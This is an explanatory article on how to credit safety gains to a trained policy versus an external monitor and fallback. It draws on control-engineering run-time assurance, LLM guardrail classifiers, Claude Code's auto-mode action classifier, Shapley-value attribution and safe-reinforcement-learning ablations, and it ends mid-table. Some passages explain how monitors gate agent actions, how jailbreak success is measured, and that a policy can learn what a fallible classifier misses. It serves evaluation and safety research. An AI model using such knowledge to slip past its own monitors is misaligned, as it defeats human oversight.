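# Attributing safety gains when an AI system combines a policy with a monitor

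## What a policy, a monitor and a fallback each do for safety

Many AI systems with a reputation for safety combine a policy with a monitor. The *policy* is the trained model or controller, taken without any outside checks. It steers a robot, writes an answer or runs a command. The *monitor* is any component outside the policy that inspects inputs, outputs or actions and can intervene. When it does, a *fallback*, such as a backup controller, a stock refusal or a weaker model, replaces the policy's choice. The three together make a *bundle*, which is usually what developers ship and what researchers test.

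This makes it hard to tell which component made the system safer. Suppose a company trains a new model, adds a new filter and reports that harmful outputs fell by 90%. Even if the figure is correct, it doesn't show whether the new model is any safer than the old one. The filter may account for nearly all of the reduction, or the model may have improved a great deal in cases the filter would have caught anyway.

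The design is older than chatbots. Control engineers call it run-time assurance, a shield or a safety filter, while people who work on language models call it a guardrail, a guard model or a classifier. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, reviewed the robotics methods and found that most shared one structure, with a monitor that judges the proposed action, a rule for changing it, and a fallback strategy that informs both. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still bases its run-time protection on the Simplex architecture, the classic version in which a switch hands control from a high-performance controller to a simpler, verified one.

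### Three bundles

In a simple robot example, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained small neural networks to keep a motor-driven pendulum upright, with the rule that it must never tilt more than one radian. The network proposes a push twenty times per simulated second, and the monitor simulates the result before the motor applies it. The monitor rejects the push if it would take the pendulum past the limit immediately, or if the pendulum would then pass the limit during a simulation of up to a hundred further steps with the backup controller in charge. Otherwise the push goes through unchanged. The backup controller is a one-line rule that pushes against the tilt, harder the further the pendulum leans.

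A system can be certain to fail before it has broken any rule. A drone flying at a wall too fast to stop, for example, has not yet crashed. The monitor therefore has to look ahead and check whether the fallback could still rescue the system after the proposed action. Hsu and colleagues point out that a clumsy fallback needs more room, so the monitor must step in sooner and more often. In theory, this reduces usefulness but not safety. *Human-AI Safety* (2024), which extends the scheme to AI systems that interact with people, has a safety theorem that holds for any fallback, provided the monitor accurately predicts whether that fallback will keep the system safe.

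The policy can be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016, sending his F-16 into a dive. The jet's automatic ground-collision system predicted the crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

In a chatbot, a classifier, here a smaller model that sorts text into allowed and forbidden, screens the user's prompt. If the prompt passes, the chatbot writes an answer, and another classifier screens it before the user gets it. If either classifier blocks the text, the user gets the fallback, which is a fixed apology sentence in the pipeline that Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) describe in *SoK*. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) put input and output classifiers around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from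 the AI company Anthropic. In the follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the classifier judges an answer together with the conversation that led to it, and a check that uses more compute runs only on content flagged by one that uses less.

Developers also train the chatbot itself to refuse harmful requests. Wang and colleagues account for this by counting a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around a model's safeguards) as successful only if the model produces the harmful content *and* the guardrail lets it through. The fallback can be a response from another model instead of an apology. When the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 block a request, it goes to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and the user gets a notice, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The user may well still get a good answer from the weaker model.

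An agent is a language model inside a *scaffold*, the prompts, tools, memory and control code that let it act. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" that checks actions before they take effect, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. The agent can read files and edit inside the project without a check. A classifier checks shell commands, web fetches and most other actions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's commentary, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking, then uses slower, written reasoning to re-examine anything it flagged. If it denies an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, a human takes over, or the process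 ends if no human is available. Auto mode became the default on several subscription plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

Other monitors work at a lower level of the system. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) intercepts system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. In the paper's example, a tool checks a software patch as advertised but also deletes a system file, and nothing in the agent's visible record looks wrong. The monitor blocks only the deletion, the tool receives an ordinary permission error, and the agent continues its task.

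In both agent designs, the fallback is largely another attempt by the policy. How well the combined system handles a block therefore depends on both the policy and the monitor, and their contributions can't be cleanly separated.

### Four measures, and what each one describes

The *violation rate* is the share of runs or steps in which the system breaks a safety rule. Measured on a bundle, it describes the policy, monitor, fallback and environment together. Hobbs and colleagues make a strict version of this point for control systems, where they treat safety as a property of the closed loop that is undefined without a controller. It helps to count attempted violations separately from completed ones. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave language models a simulated bank with a transfer limit. In one version the software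 blocked forbidden transfers and counted the attempts, and in the other it let them go through and counted the results. Attempts are much better evidence about the policy than outcomes after blocking, though they also change with the scaffold and with whatever the agent learns from a denial.

The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful result. It depends on the attack as much as on the system under attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how it varies with the system's settings, the harmful goals on the test list, the attacker's resources, the number of tries and the judge that decides what counts as success. The number of tries alone can outweigh all the other factors. A prompt that works once in a hundred attempts will work at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time. The judge's effect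 is less obvious, but two equally safe systems get different scores if the judge misreads one of them more often. Bundles seem especially prone to this, since a stock refusal is easier to grade than a policy's own half-helpful answer.

Some evaluators therefore report a separate number for the monitor. Wang and colleagues count how many attacks pass the guardrail, regardless of how the model responds. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) does the same for robots. It holds the agent fixed, swaps guardrails in and out, and reports both how often dangerous instructions get past the guardrail and how often the hazard occurs. The hazard figure is typically lower, because an instruction that gets through does not always lead to a successful action.

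The *false refusal rate* is the share of harmless requests or actions that the system blocks. For a bundle, it combines the policy's refusals with the monitor's blocks, whereas the "false positive rate" in work on guardrails normally counts only the monitor's blocks. The rate largely reflects how sensitive the developer chose to make the system. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to trigger on some requests that were probably benign, as a margin against missed attacks, and accepted more false alarms when it retrained one of them in June 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the commercial reason, which is that a very broad biology filter let the company release the model while it worked on a narrower one. A bundle with many false refusals might therefore still contain a policy that rarely refuses harmless requests.

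The last measure is the *intervention rate*, the share of steps or requests on which the monitor overrides the policy. It depends on how badly the policy behaves, but also on the monitor's strictness and the fallback's quality. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of conversational attacks on tool-using agents, one monitor blocked more than four times as large a share of the calls it checked as another did. One company that uses auto mode found a denial in roughly a tenth of its session transcripts, and Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. That may be right, but an agent that proposes many dangerous commands could produce the same rate, and so could a classifier that blocks many harmless ones. The rate becomes informative when either the policy or the monitor is held fixed. Hobbs and colleagues use it to compare monitors under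 the same controller, and it can also be used to compare policies under the same monitor.

### Three questions behind one score

A single safety score for a bundle tends to stand in for the answers to three different questions.

- How safe is the bundle? To find out, test it as deployed.
- How safe is the policy alone? For this, switch the monitor off and run the test again.
- How much does the policy add once the monitor is there? This takes the *old* policy behind the *same* monitor, and evaluators easily forget to run it.

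An *ablation* is an experiment that removes or replaces one component to see what changes. A *matched baseline* is a comparison system that differs only in the component under study. Hamilton and colleagues ran the monitor-off test on every agent they trained because a policy that learns with a monitor in place can come to rely on it. They call an agent dependent if its performance drops significantly when the monitor is removed. A dependent policy can still perform very well together with its monitor.

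Skipping the matched baseline leads to the first of two errors, *inflation*. In a hypothetical case, a monitor catches four of every five violations, whichever policy produces them.

| Violations per 100 tasks | No monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 20 | 4 |
| New policy | 15 | 3 |

The new policy prevents five violations without the monitor but only one with it, because the monitor would have caught the other four anyway. Either number might be the right one to quote, depending on what the reader wants to know. The developer instead credits the new policy with preventing 17 violations, which is wrong in either case because it compares the old policy alone, with 20 violations, to the new policy plus the monitor, with 3.

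More than one baseline can be honest, and the choice affects whether a system looks safer. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode, given its rate of missed dangerous actions, is a large improvement for someone who had been running the agent with no checks but arguably a step back for someone who had been carefully reviewing every action.

The opposite error is *concealment*, where a strong monitor hides an improvement in the policy. Suppose the old policy proposes something dangerous on 200 of 1,000 tasks and the new one on 20. With a monitor that stops 99% of dangerous proposals, the old system fails about twice and the new one most likely not at all. A gap this small could easily be luck, so a careful evaluator would report no clear difference. The evaluator could have seen the improvement in the log of interventions, which would list roughly 200 overrides for the old policy and 20 for the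 new one, assuming few false alarms.

If the monitor is perfect, the number of violations can't show how safe the policy is on its own. Hobbs and colleagues call a run-time assurance mechanism "assured" when its output is always verifiably safe. Such a mechanism keeps the system safe with any controller, as long as the model of the system is correct, so an excellent controller and a terrible one would both have zero violations.

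Hiding which model answered makes ability harder to measure, as well as safety. Independent testers who tried to evaluate Fable 5 on its release found that some prompts drew refusals and others went to Opus 4.8, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that they could not readily tell which model they were getting. They had set out to measure Fable 5, but their scores measured the combined system.

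### When the policy's share matters

If the parts never come apart, the policy's share is mostly of academic interest. They come apart quite often.

Monitors can be turned off, or do not act in some conditions. The requirements for the F-16 system let the pilot turn it off, and they forbid an automatic recovery during landing, during aerial refuelling, at very low speed and when a supporting subsystem has failed. Safety then depends on the pilot alone. A monitor may also be unable to detect or prevent some kinds of harm. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a monitor that checks an agent's tool calls against formally verified rules, so it cannot stop an attack whose harm lies in the text of the reply. Unless another check covers the text, only the model's own training can prevent that harm.

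The starkest case is when a developer releases the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without a classifier, leaving only the safety that training put into the policy. If the developer published the bundle's score alongside the weights, that score would apply to a product that the downloader does not have to use.

The same model can also be deployed with different checks. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was restricted to a small group of trusted partners. A safety figure for one cannot be applied to the other unless someone has separated the model's contribution from that of the classifiers. A customer also cannot assume that a guardrail will work as well with a new model as it did with the previous one. In the tests in *RAIL Guard* (2026), the kind of check that worked best differed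 from model to model.

Sometimes only the combined system's safety matters. A person who uses a hosted chatbot cannot opt out of its classifiers, and has no reason to care which component blocked someone else's request for help building a weapon. Joos and Pradel state that their system does not try to prevent manipulation of the model, only the harmful effects of that manipulation. In control engineering, this is a large part of the appeal of using a monitor. Hobbs and colleagues note that with a verified monitor in place, engineers can replace the main controller without repeating the safety verification, and can try out new controllers on real hardware.

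But that argument is only as strong as the monitor, and the monitors used with language models have no such proof. Anthropic writes that full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any AI model, which is one reason it also trains the model to decline dangerous requests. Hobbs and colleagues do not present run-time assurance as a substitute for some confidence in the controller itself, even for aircraft.

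## How a joint safety gain can be divided between components

A developer who has changed both the policy and the monitor needs to measure the failure rates of the old and new policies, each with the monitor off and with it on, to see what each change did. The table below shows these four rates for an invented system. The comparison that causes inflation uses only two of them, from opposite corners of the table.

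| Failures per 100 tasks (invented) | Monitor off | Monitor on |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 40 | 4 |
| New policy | 20 | 3 |

The two changes together cut the failure rate from 40% to 3%, a gain of 37 percentage points. A component's *marginal contribution* is the change in safety from adding it while the other component stays fixed, so each component has two. The new policy lowers the failure rate by 20 points with the monitor off and by 1 point with it on. The monitor lowers it by 36 points with the old policy and by 17 with the new one.

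The *interaction* is how much one component's effect changes when the other is present. For the policy it is 1 − 20 = −19 points, and for the monitor it is 17 − 36 = −19. The two calculations always agree. The negative interaction here means that the components overlap. An interaction can also be positive. For example, a new policy might fail as often as the old one when it runs alone, but in cruder ways that the monitor catches more easily. A test with the monitor off would show no safety gain from that policy.

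Because the components' gains overlap, neither of the obvious shortcuts produces shares that add up to the joint gain of 37 points. Adding each component separately to the old system gives gains of 20 and 36 points, which sum to 56 because this method counts the 19 overlapping points twice. Removing each component separately from the finished system gives losses of 1 and 17 points, which sum to only 18 because this method leaves the overlapping points out.

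The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, divides a joint gain into shares that always sum to the total. Each component's share is the gain from adding it, averaged over every order in which the components could be added. With two components, there are two orders. If the policy is added first, it contributes 20 points and the monitor then contributes 17. If the monitor is added first, it contributes 36 and the policy then contributes 1. The policy's Shapley value is therefore (20 + 1) / 2 = 10.5 points, about 28% of the 37-point joint gain, and the monitor's is (36 + 17) / 2 = 26.5 points.

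### Why no division is uniquely right

The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing a joint gain that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable components get equal shares, a component that never changes the result gets nothing, and a component's shares from two tests add up to its share from the combined test. These conditions are sensible for splitting a profit, but an evaluator still has to make several choices before applying the rule, and those choices can change the shares a lot.

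The division depends partly on the scale. Percentage points treat a fall from 40% to 39% as equal to a fall from 4% to 3%, though the first removes only 2.5% of failures and the second removes 25%. A logarithmic scale measures ratios. On that scale, the new policy's gain is ln(40/20) ≈ 0.69 with the monitor off and ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29 with it on, which average 0.49. The total gain is ln(40/3) ≈ 2.59, so the policy's share is about 19%, compared with 28% when measured in percentage points.

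The apparent amount of interaction also depends on the scale. For the example to have no interaction in percentage points, the new policy behind the monitor would need a failure rate of −16%. A strong monitor leaves so few failures that the policy's effect in points has to shrink, whatever the policy. On the logarithmic scale, no interaction would mean a failure rate of 2%. The actual rate is slightly higher, at 3%, because the monitor stops 90% of the old policy's failures but only 85% of the new one's.

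The evaluator also has to decide what counts as one component, and this choice affects the Shapley shares. Suppose the monitor consists of two classifiers that catch exactly the same failures, and the evaluator lists them separately. The system behaves just as before, but the policy comes first in a third of the possible orders instead of half, so its Shapley share drops from 28 to 20 percentage points.

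Other rules are also defensible. Dividing the 37 points in proportion to what each component achieves alone gives the policy 36%. Crediting each component with the gain it added when the developer introduced it gives the policy 54% if it came first and 3% if the monitor did.

Different ways of dividing the credit give nearly the same result when the components hardly interact. *SAVOIR* (2026), a study of training language models for social conversation, tested two parts of its training method in all four combinations. One part alone raised the score by 3.1%, the other alone by 4.2%, and both together by 7.5%, almost exactly the sum. The smaller part gets 41% of the credit if it is added first and 44% if it is added second.

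Systems with more components are harder to summarise and take more runs to test. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components, measuring capability rather than safety. Each further component would have doubled the number of runs. According to Liu, earlier scaffold research had at best varied one component at a time. In Liu's tests, adding a self-reflection prompt to tool use lowered a small model's score on a question-answering test by 0.072 and raised a larger model's by the same amount. Planning had a negative Shapley value in the small model, meaning it made the agent worse on average.

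*Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025), an early attempt to credit the modules of an agent this way, reports that modules with high values combine predictably. Liu's results only partly support this. A simple model with one fixed effect per component explained about 92% of the variation in the small model's scores, which suggests that interactions were modest overall, probably because tool use mattered far more than anything else. However, 18 of the 20 largest departures from diminishing returns involved a component that hurt in one combination and helped in another, a reversal that an average hides.

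For most practical decisions the cells are more useful than any share.

| Decision (invented figures) | Change in failure rate |
|---|---|
| Add the monitor to the old policy | 40% to 4% |
| Upgrade the policy behind the existing monitor | 4% to 3% |
| Publish the new policy's weights instead of the old ones, for use without a monitor | 40% to 20% |
| Remove the monitor after the upgrade | 3% to 20% |
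| Use the new policy as a replacement for the monitor | 4% to 20% |

Upgrading the policy behind an existing monitor is probably the most common of these decisions, and its effect is the hardest to measure. For an 80% chance of detecting the drop from 40% to 20% at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator using separate random samples of tasks needs about 80 tasks per cell. Detecting the drop from 4% to 3% takes about 5,300 per cell. A Shapley share calculated from a few hundred tasks would look precise even though one of its inputs was mostly noise.

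### A monitor in training, at deployment, or both

A monitor can act while the policy is still learning, as well as on a finished policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error against a numerical reward, and engineers often run the monitor during training to keep a robot from wrecking itself. The monitor then influences which policy training produces. That policy may be safer even if the monitor is never used again, or it may depend on the monitor to stay safe.

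The design therefore needs a further split, between policies trained with and without the monitor. These figures are also invented.

| Failures per 100 tasks (invented) | Monitor off at deployment | Monitor on at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the monitor | 20 | 3 |
| Trained with the monitor | 30 | 2 |

Training with the monitor raises the failure rate by 10 points if the monitor is later removed and lowers it by 1 point if the monitor stays on. Whether this training made the policy safer therefore depends on whether the monitor stays on. If the developer has also switched from an old training method to a new one, the complete design has eight cells.

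Training a policy with a monitor can mean letting the monitor override the policy's actions, penalizing the policy for triggering overrides, or both. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trains controllers that choose how long to wait between control updates, where longer waits save communication. When the researchers disabled the monitor, the best controller's interval fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum and from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds on a pole balanced on a cart. They credit the monitor with both shaping what the policy learns and providing a safety floor at deployment. But the ablation removed both the override and the penalty, so the result can't separate their contributions. Hamilton and colleagues included a useful control group of agents that had no monitor in training but lost reward whenever they broke a safety rule.

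The boundary between policy and monitor is partly a convention. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) study filters that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. An engineer can treat the filter as part of the environment, which then corrects the policy's unsafe actions, or as the last layer of the policy, in which case training takes the filter's effect into account directly. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable performance is the same either way. But if the filter counts as part of the policy, the policy is safe by construction and gets all the credit for safety, even though the software does the same work in both cases. A report on such a system therefore has to state whether it counts the filter as part of the policy.

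### What a matched baseline must hold fixed

Each comparison in these tables assumes a matched baseline. To credit a gain to the policy, an evaluator has to use the same test and the same monitor, including its threshold and fallback. The false refusal rate should match too, since any system can reduce failures by refusing more often.

The requirements to keep the monitor the same and to match false refusal rates can conflict. If the new policy refuses more harmless requests than the old one, combining it with the same monitor will usually produce a higher false refusal rate. The evaluator could equalize the rates by loosening the monitor, but that would change the monitor. I know of no clean way to meet both requirements in this case.

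The next best option is to run each bundle at several monitor thresholds and plot failures against false refusals. The plot at least shows whether the new policy is better at every setting or only at some.

The defenses being compared must also face the same attacker effort. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which a new attack had a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%. The new attack got 392 responses per harmful goal and counted only the best one, while the older attack got a single response. If two defenses faced such unequal attackers, one could look almost three times as safe because of that difference alone.

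Comparing systems under equal attack effort means keeping the attacker's budget and harmful goals the same while letting the prompts differ. An attacker would write different prompts for different systems, so replaying prompts developed against the old policy makes the new one look safer than it is. The goals should also be actually harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten prompts that one published test set listed as violating OpenAI's rules on political activities, and judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. A policy that sensibly answers the acceptable prompts scores as less safe than one that refuses them all.

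Unequal tuning or computing power can make a component seem to add more safety than it does. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate safe-learning studies from the original code, they found that some researchers had tuned their own method but not the baseline. Some had given only their own agents easier starting positions, or had made the baseline learn to recover from crashes that would have ended any real run. Almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared once Hamilton and colleagues corrected for these differences. If a policy reasons for longer before it answers, or the monitor is a second large model, the baseline should get a comparable amount of computing power.

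Finally, the grader has to be equally accurate on both systems, and using the same grader doesn't guarantee that. If attacks truly succeed at a rate α, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = (true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α)).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems and the grader is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the grader recognises 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failed attacks as successes on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second.

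### When the monitor is perfect

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the limiting case, in which the monitor never lets a failure through. The *failure set* contains the states that must never occur, such as a collision. Excluding these states and those from which failure is already unavoidable leaves Ω*, the largest set of states from which some policy can stay safe forever. An action counts as safe if every state it could lead to lies in Ω*.

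A *perfect safety filter* is a rule φ that takes the current state *s* and the proposed action *a* and returns the action φ(*s*, *a*) that the system will carry out. For every state in Ω*, it meets two conditions:

- φ(*s*, *a*) is safe, whatever the proposal *a* was.
- If *a* is already safe, then φ(*s*, *a*) = *a*.

The *filtered decision process* is the original environment with this filter built in. φ(*s*, *a*), instead of the agent's action *a*, determines the agent's reward and the probabilities of what happens next, and the agent does not observe the substitution. Oh et al. call this a "bubble-wrapped" environment.

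Their theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every training run starts inside Ω*, that the environment doesn't change over time and that rewards are bounded, along with some technical conditions. Under these conditions, the filtered system never leaves Ω*, whatever policies a learning algorithm tries during training. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges on the filtered one. If a policy is within ε of the best possible reward in the filtered environment, then running it through the same filter in the original environment gives a reward within ε of the best that any perfectly safe policy could get there.

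The last part follows from what the filter can output. It turns every proposal into a safe action and leaves safe actions alone, so its possible outputs are exactly the safe actions. Choosing among all actions and then filtering therefore offers the same options as choosing among the safe actions directly. The two problems have identical equations for the best achievable reward, and those equations have only one solution, so the best achievable reward is the same in both.

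For attribution, the safety guarantee is the important part. It holds for *every* policy, even one that tries to crash, so a violation rate of zero carries no information about the policy. The guarantee requires only that the filter's output is always safe. A perfect filter also leaves safe proposals unchanged, which matters for performance.

*Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) describes a standard filter that computes a safety value for each state. The value is zero at the edge of the region where failure becomes unavoidable. While the value is positive, an arbitrary controller, possibly designed without regard for safety, chooses the actions. When the value reaches zero, the filter switches to the action that best preserves safety.

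In the invented example, a perfect monitor would change the right-hand column to 0 and 0. The policy would still remove 20 points with the monitor off but nothing with it on, so its Shapley value would be 10 of 40 points, or 25%. That is an odd amount of credit, because with the monitor on, any other policy would do no worse. The figure is correctly calculated, but it comes entirely from the policy's value with the monitor off, which is irrelevant to a reader who knows the monitor will always be on. On a logarithmic scale, the policy's share instead shrinks towards zero as the monitor approaches perfection.

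A policy trained behind such a filter can also stay unsafe indefinitely. Markgraf and colleagues attribute this to *action aliasing*. Their filter maps many different unsafe actions to the same safe one, so they all earn the same reward. If one proposal is slightly too fast and another is wildly too fast, the reward does not push the policy towards the slower one. In a simplified drone example, 50 rounds of policy updates never brought the proposed action into the safe set. The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed action and the executed one.

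### Can the intervention rate stand in?

If failures don't reveal whether a policy is good or bad, the obvious substitute is to count how often the monitor intervenes. That count depends on what the policy proposes, but also on several other factors.

A cautious monitor overrides safe actions. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) points out that a verified monitor accepts only the actions it can prove safe, which may be a small part of all safe actions. If a monitor requires two metres of clearance, a driving policy that reliably keeps one metre from the wall will trigger it constantly without being in danger. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) proposes a measure of this caution, ε, where zero means that the filter intervenes only when the policy's action would leave no safe continuation. Reporting such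 a figure beside the intervention rate would help, though few monitors outside control engineering have the mathematical model needed to calculate it.

Overrides also change what happens afterwards. A monitor may rescue a policy that would have crashed after three seconds, then have to rescue it fifty more times in situations the policy would never have reached alone. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies of this "chattering", in which a policy that does not account for the filter keeps attempting the same unsafe action. A single correction can also be enough, if it puts the system in a state where the policy behaves well. Two policies that are equally dangerous on their own can therefore have very different intervention rates with the same monitor.

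Some monitors prevent unsafe proposals, so there are no corrections to count. With *action masking*, for example, the policy can only choose from a set of safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues compared masking with two methods that correct actions afterwards, and had to define the intervention rate differently for masking. For the correcting methods, it was the share of steps on which the monitor changed the action. For masking, it was the average size of the safe set during a run, relative to its size when the system is at rest. Their version of masking for continuous actions also rescales every choice to fit the safe set, so counting changed actions would have been useless. Their graph plots both quantities on one axis, although they measure different things.

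The intervention rate also depends on training incentives. In Krasowski and colleagues' drone experiments, adding a penalty for each override gave the lowest intervention rates and the highest rewards. A low rate is a good sign if the monitor is verified, because a policy that stays within the monitor's limits is safe, but if the monitor is a fallible classifier, the policy may have learned what the classifier misses.

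A very high override rate gives some information about each component's contribution. In one variant of the pendulum system in *Learning When to Act*, the monitor overrode the policy on 80.6% of steps, and the combination behaved like a conventional controller. The learned policy therefore contributed little to whatever safety the combination had.

Very low override rates are more useful, provided one counts runs with any override instead of individual steps. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, rely on the fact that a monitored run is identical to an unmonitored one until the first override. Suppose that in 1,000 runs the monitor overrides the policy in 5, and 2 of the others end in failure. The policy alone would have completed the remaining 993 safely, so it could have failed in at most 7. This bound holds even with a poor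 monitor, because the combined system's failures include any that the monitor misses. It requires that the policy behave the same way whether or not a monitor is present, and that the 1,000 runs resemble the conditions of real use.

The number of times a monitor steps in doesn't show how often the policy would have failed without it. If the monitor steps in during 400 of 1,000 runs, the policy alone might have failed in anywhere from none to all 400 of them. Finding out requires testing the policy with the monitor off.

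Wagener and colleagues turn the same idea into a training method. Training treats an override as the end of the policy's run and reduces its reward, so a policy that learns well rarely triggers one. They prove that such a policy, running without the monitor, is at most slightly more likely to fail than the monitored version, and the difference depends on how far training fell short of the best possible result. The proof assumes that every state has at least one action the monitor would accept. The method loses some performance if the best policy would have triggered the monitor often.

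### The case for judging policy and filter as a pair

Oh and colleagues start from the same point but recommend training and deploying the policy with the filter in place, without requiring the policy to be safe on its own. An engineer can build the filter once and reuse it across tasks, as long as the machine's behaviour and the list of forbidden states stay the same. The policy's designers can concentrate on performance, and the theorem shows that using the filter does not reduce performance in the long run. On this view, credit is easy to assign. The filter gets all the credit for safety, and the policy gets credit for how well the system does its job, which varies between policies behind the same filter.

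This is a good argument when the filter is valid and always present, because making the bare policy safer would then affect no one. But some monitors can't be deployed with the policy. Wagener and colleagues mention monitors that depend on heavy computation available only during training. The policy is then used without the monitor, so the safety of the bare policy is what matters.

Perfect filters are also hard to compute. According to Oh and colleagues, the exact method doesn't scale beyond six continuous state variables. Their simulated tasks had at least 40, so they used learned approximations, one of which let some violations through. When a filter can make mistakes, a policy that rarely goes near the limits gives it fewer chances to do so, and the policy's marginal contribution behind the filter is no longer zero.

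## Safe reinforcement learning: experiments with the monitor switched off

A simulated robot can crash without doing any damage, so researchers in safe reinforcement learning can turn the monitor off and see what the policy does alone. Some policies behave much as before, others fail almost immediately, and a few still reach their goal but break the safety rule most of the way there. The outcome depends partly on what the training software recorded each time the monitor intervened.

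### What the policy learns from an override

Krasowski and colleagues sort monitors into three types by how they change an action. Masking and projection to the closest safe action came up earlier. The third type, *replacement*, swaps an unsafe action for a random safe one or for the fallback controller's choice.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy on records of experience, which typically hold what the policy observed, the action, the reward and what the policy observed next. Training makes actions that led to high rewards more likely. When the monitor overrides the policy, the system executes a different action from the one the policy proposed, and the programmer has to decide which of the two to record.

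Imagine a simulated spacecraft closing in on another. The policy proposes full thrust, the monitor brakes instead, and the craft docks gently. The programmer has four main options:

- Record full thrust together with the gentle docking. The policy learns that full thrust ends well, which is true only while the monitor is there.
- Record the same thing but subtract a penalty for the override. The policy then learns caution, as long as the penalty outweighs whatever the fast approach earns.
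- Record the braking. The policy learns, correctly, that braking works here, but it has no record of what full thrust would have done.
- Record the penalized proposal and the braking as two separate experiences.

Recording the executed action works better with some learning algorithms than with others. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn from actions another controller chose. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is *on-policy*, meaning that it assumes its current policy generated the data. That assumption fails if the monitor keeps inserting actions that the policy would almost never choose. Hamilton and colleagues left for future work another option, in which the software would simulate the rejected action and record the estimated result. The policy could then learn that an action leads to a crash without the crash taking place. This option currently works only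 with off-policy algorithms.

Recording the policy's proposed action without a penalty has been the most common choice. Of the 20 general-purpose methods that Krasowski and colleagues list besides their own, eight do this, including three masking methods, where the proposed and executed actions are the same. Six add a penalty and two record the executed action. The remaining four use a special algorithm, add the monitor only at deployment or have no entry.

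Masking also keeps a policy from learning what happens when it takes unsafe actions. Suppose a policy puts 60% of its probability on an unsafe action and 30% and 10% on two safe ones. The mask removes the unsafe action and rescales the other two to 75% and 25%. Because the agent never tries the unsafe action, it never experiences the bad outcomes that would lower the 60%, and that probability may well return in full when the mask is removed.

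Krasowski and colleagues compared several of these options on a simulated drone that had to hover in place despite random disturbances. They ran each of five learning algorithms with ten random seeds (numbers that initialize a run's random choices). No monitored agent broke the safety rule, while agents without a monitor still did so occasionally after their training had levelled off. When the record held plain proposals, replacement earned more reward than projection and needed far fewer overrides. This is partly because projection leaves the drone at the edge of what is safe, where few of the next actions are safe and the monitor tends to have to override again.

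Penalizing overrides helped with both projection and replacement. Recording the executed action helped projection but hurt replacement, probably because a random safe action is often far from anything the policy would have chosen. The effect was strongest with PPO.

This is good evidence for using a penalty when the monitor will stay on. It is weaker evidence about the policies themselves, because the main comparison covers only two of the four combinations of training and testing: policies trained and tested with the monitor, and policies trained and tested without it. The baselines were also learning algorithms with no safety constraint, so the benchmark can't show whether a constrained method would have learned the same caution without a monitor.

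### 880 agents with the monitor on and off

The most complete experiment of this kind is the 2022 study by Hamilton and colleagues. They trained 880 agents, using ten seeds for each of 88 combinations of task, monitor, algorithm and way of handling overrides. They then tested every agent with and without a monitor, using 100 test runs to estimate its performance.

Besides the pendulum, the tasks were two- and three-dimensional versions of spacecraft docking. One craft starts at rest, 100 to 150 metres from another, and has to come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 metres per second. The main safety rule is a speed limit that falls as the craft approaches, from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres. An agent can therefore exceed the limit on the way and still dock successfully.

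Two of the four monitors hand control to a fallback controller, and two use projection. Within each pair, one monitor checks the craft against a safe region computed in advance, and the other runs a simulation to check whether the fallback could still rescue it. The table shows results for PPO agents in two-dimensional docking, using the monitor that simulates the fallback and hands control to it.

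| Training setup | Success, monitor on | Success, monitor off | Steps in violation per run, monitor off | Steps per run, monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 73.4% | 26.6% | 144 | 321 |
| No monitor, penalty for violations | 91.0% | 92.7% | 1 | 697 |
| Monitor, proposal recorded | 92.0% | 34.1% | 148 | 176 |
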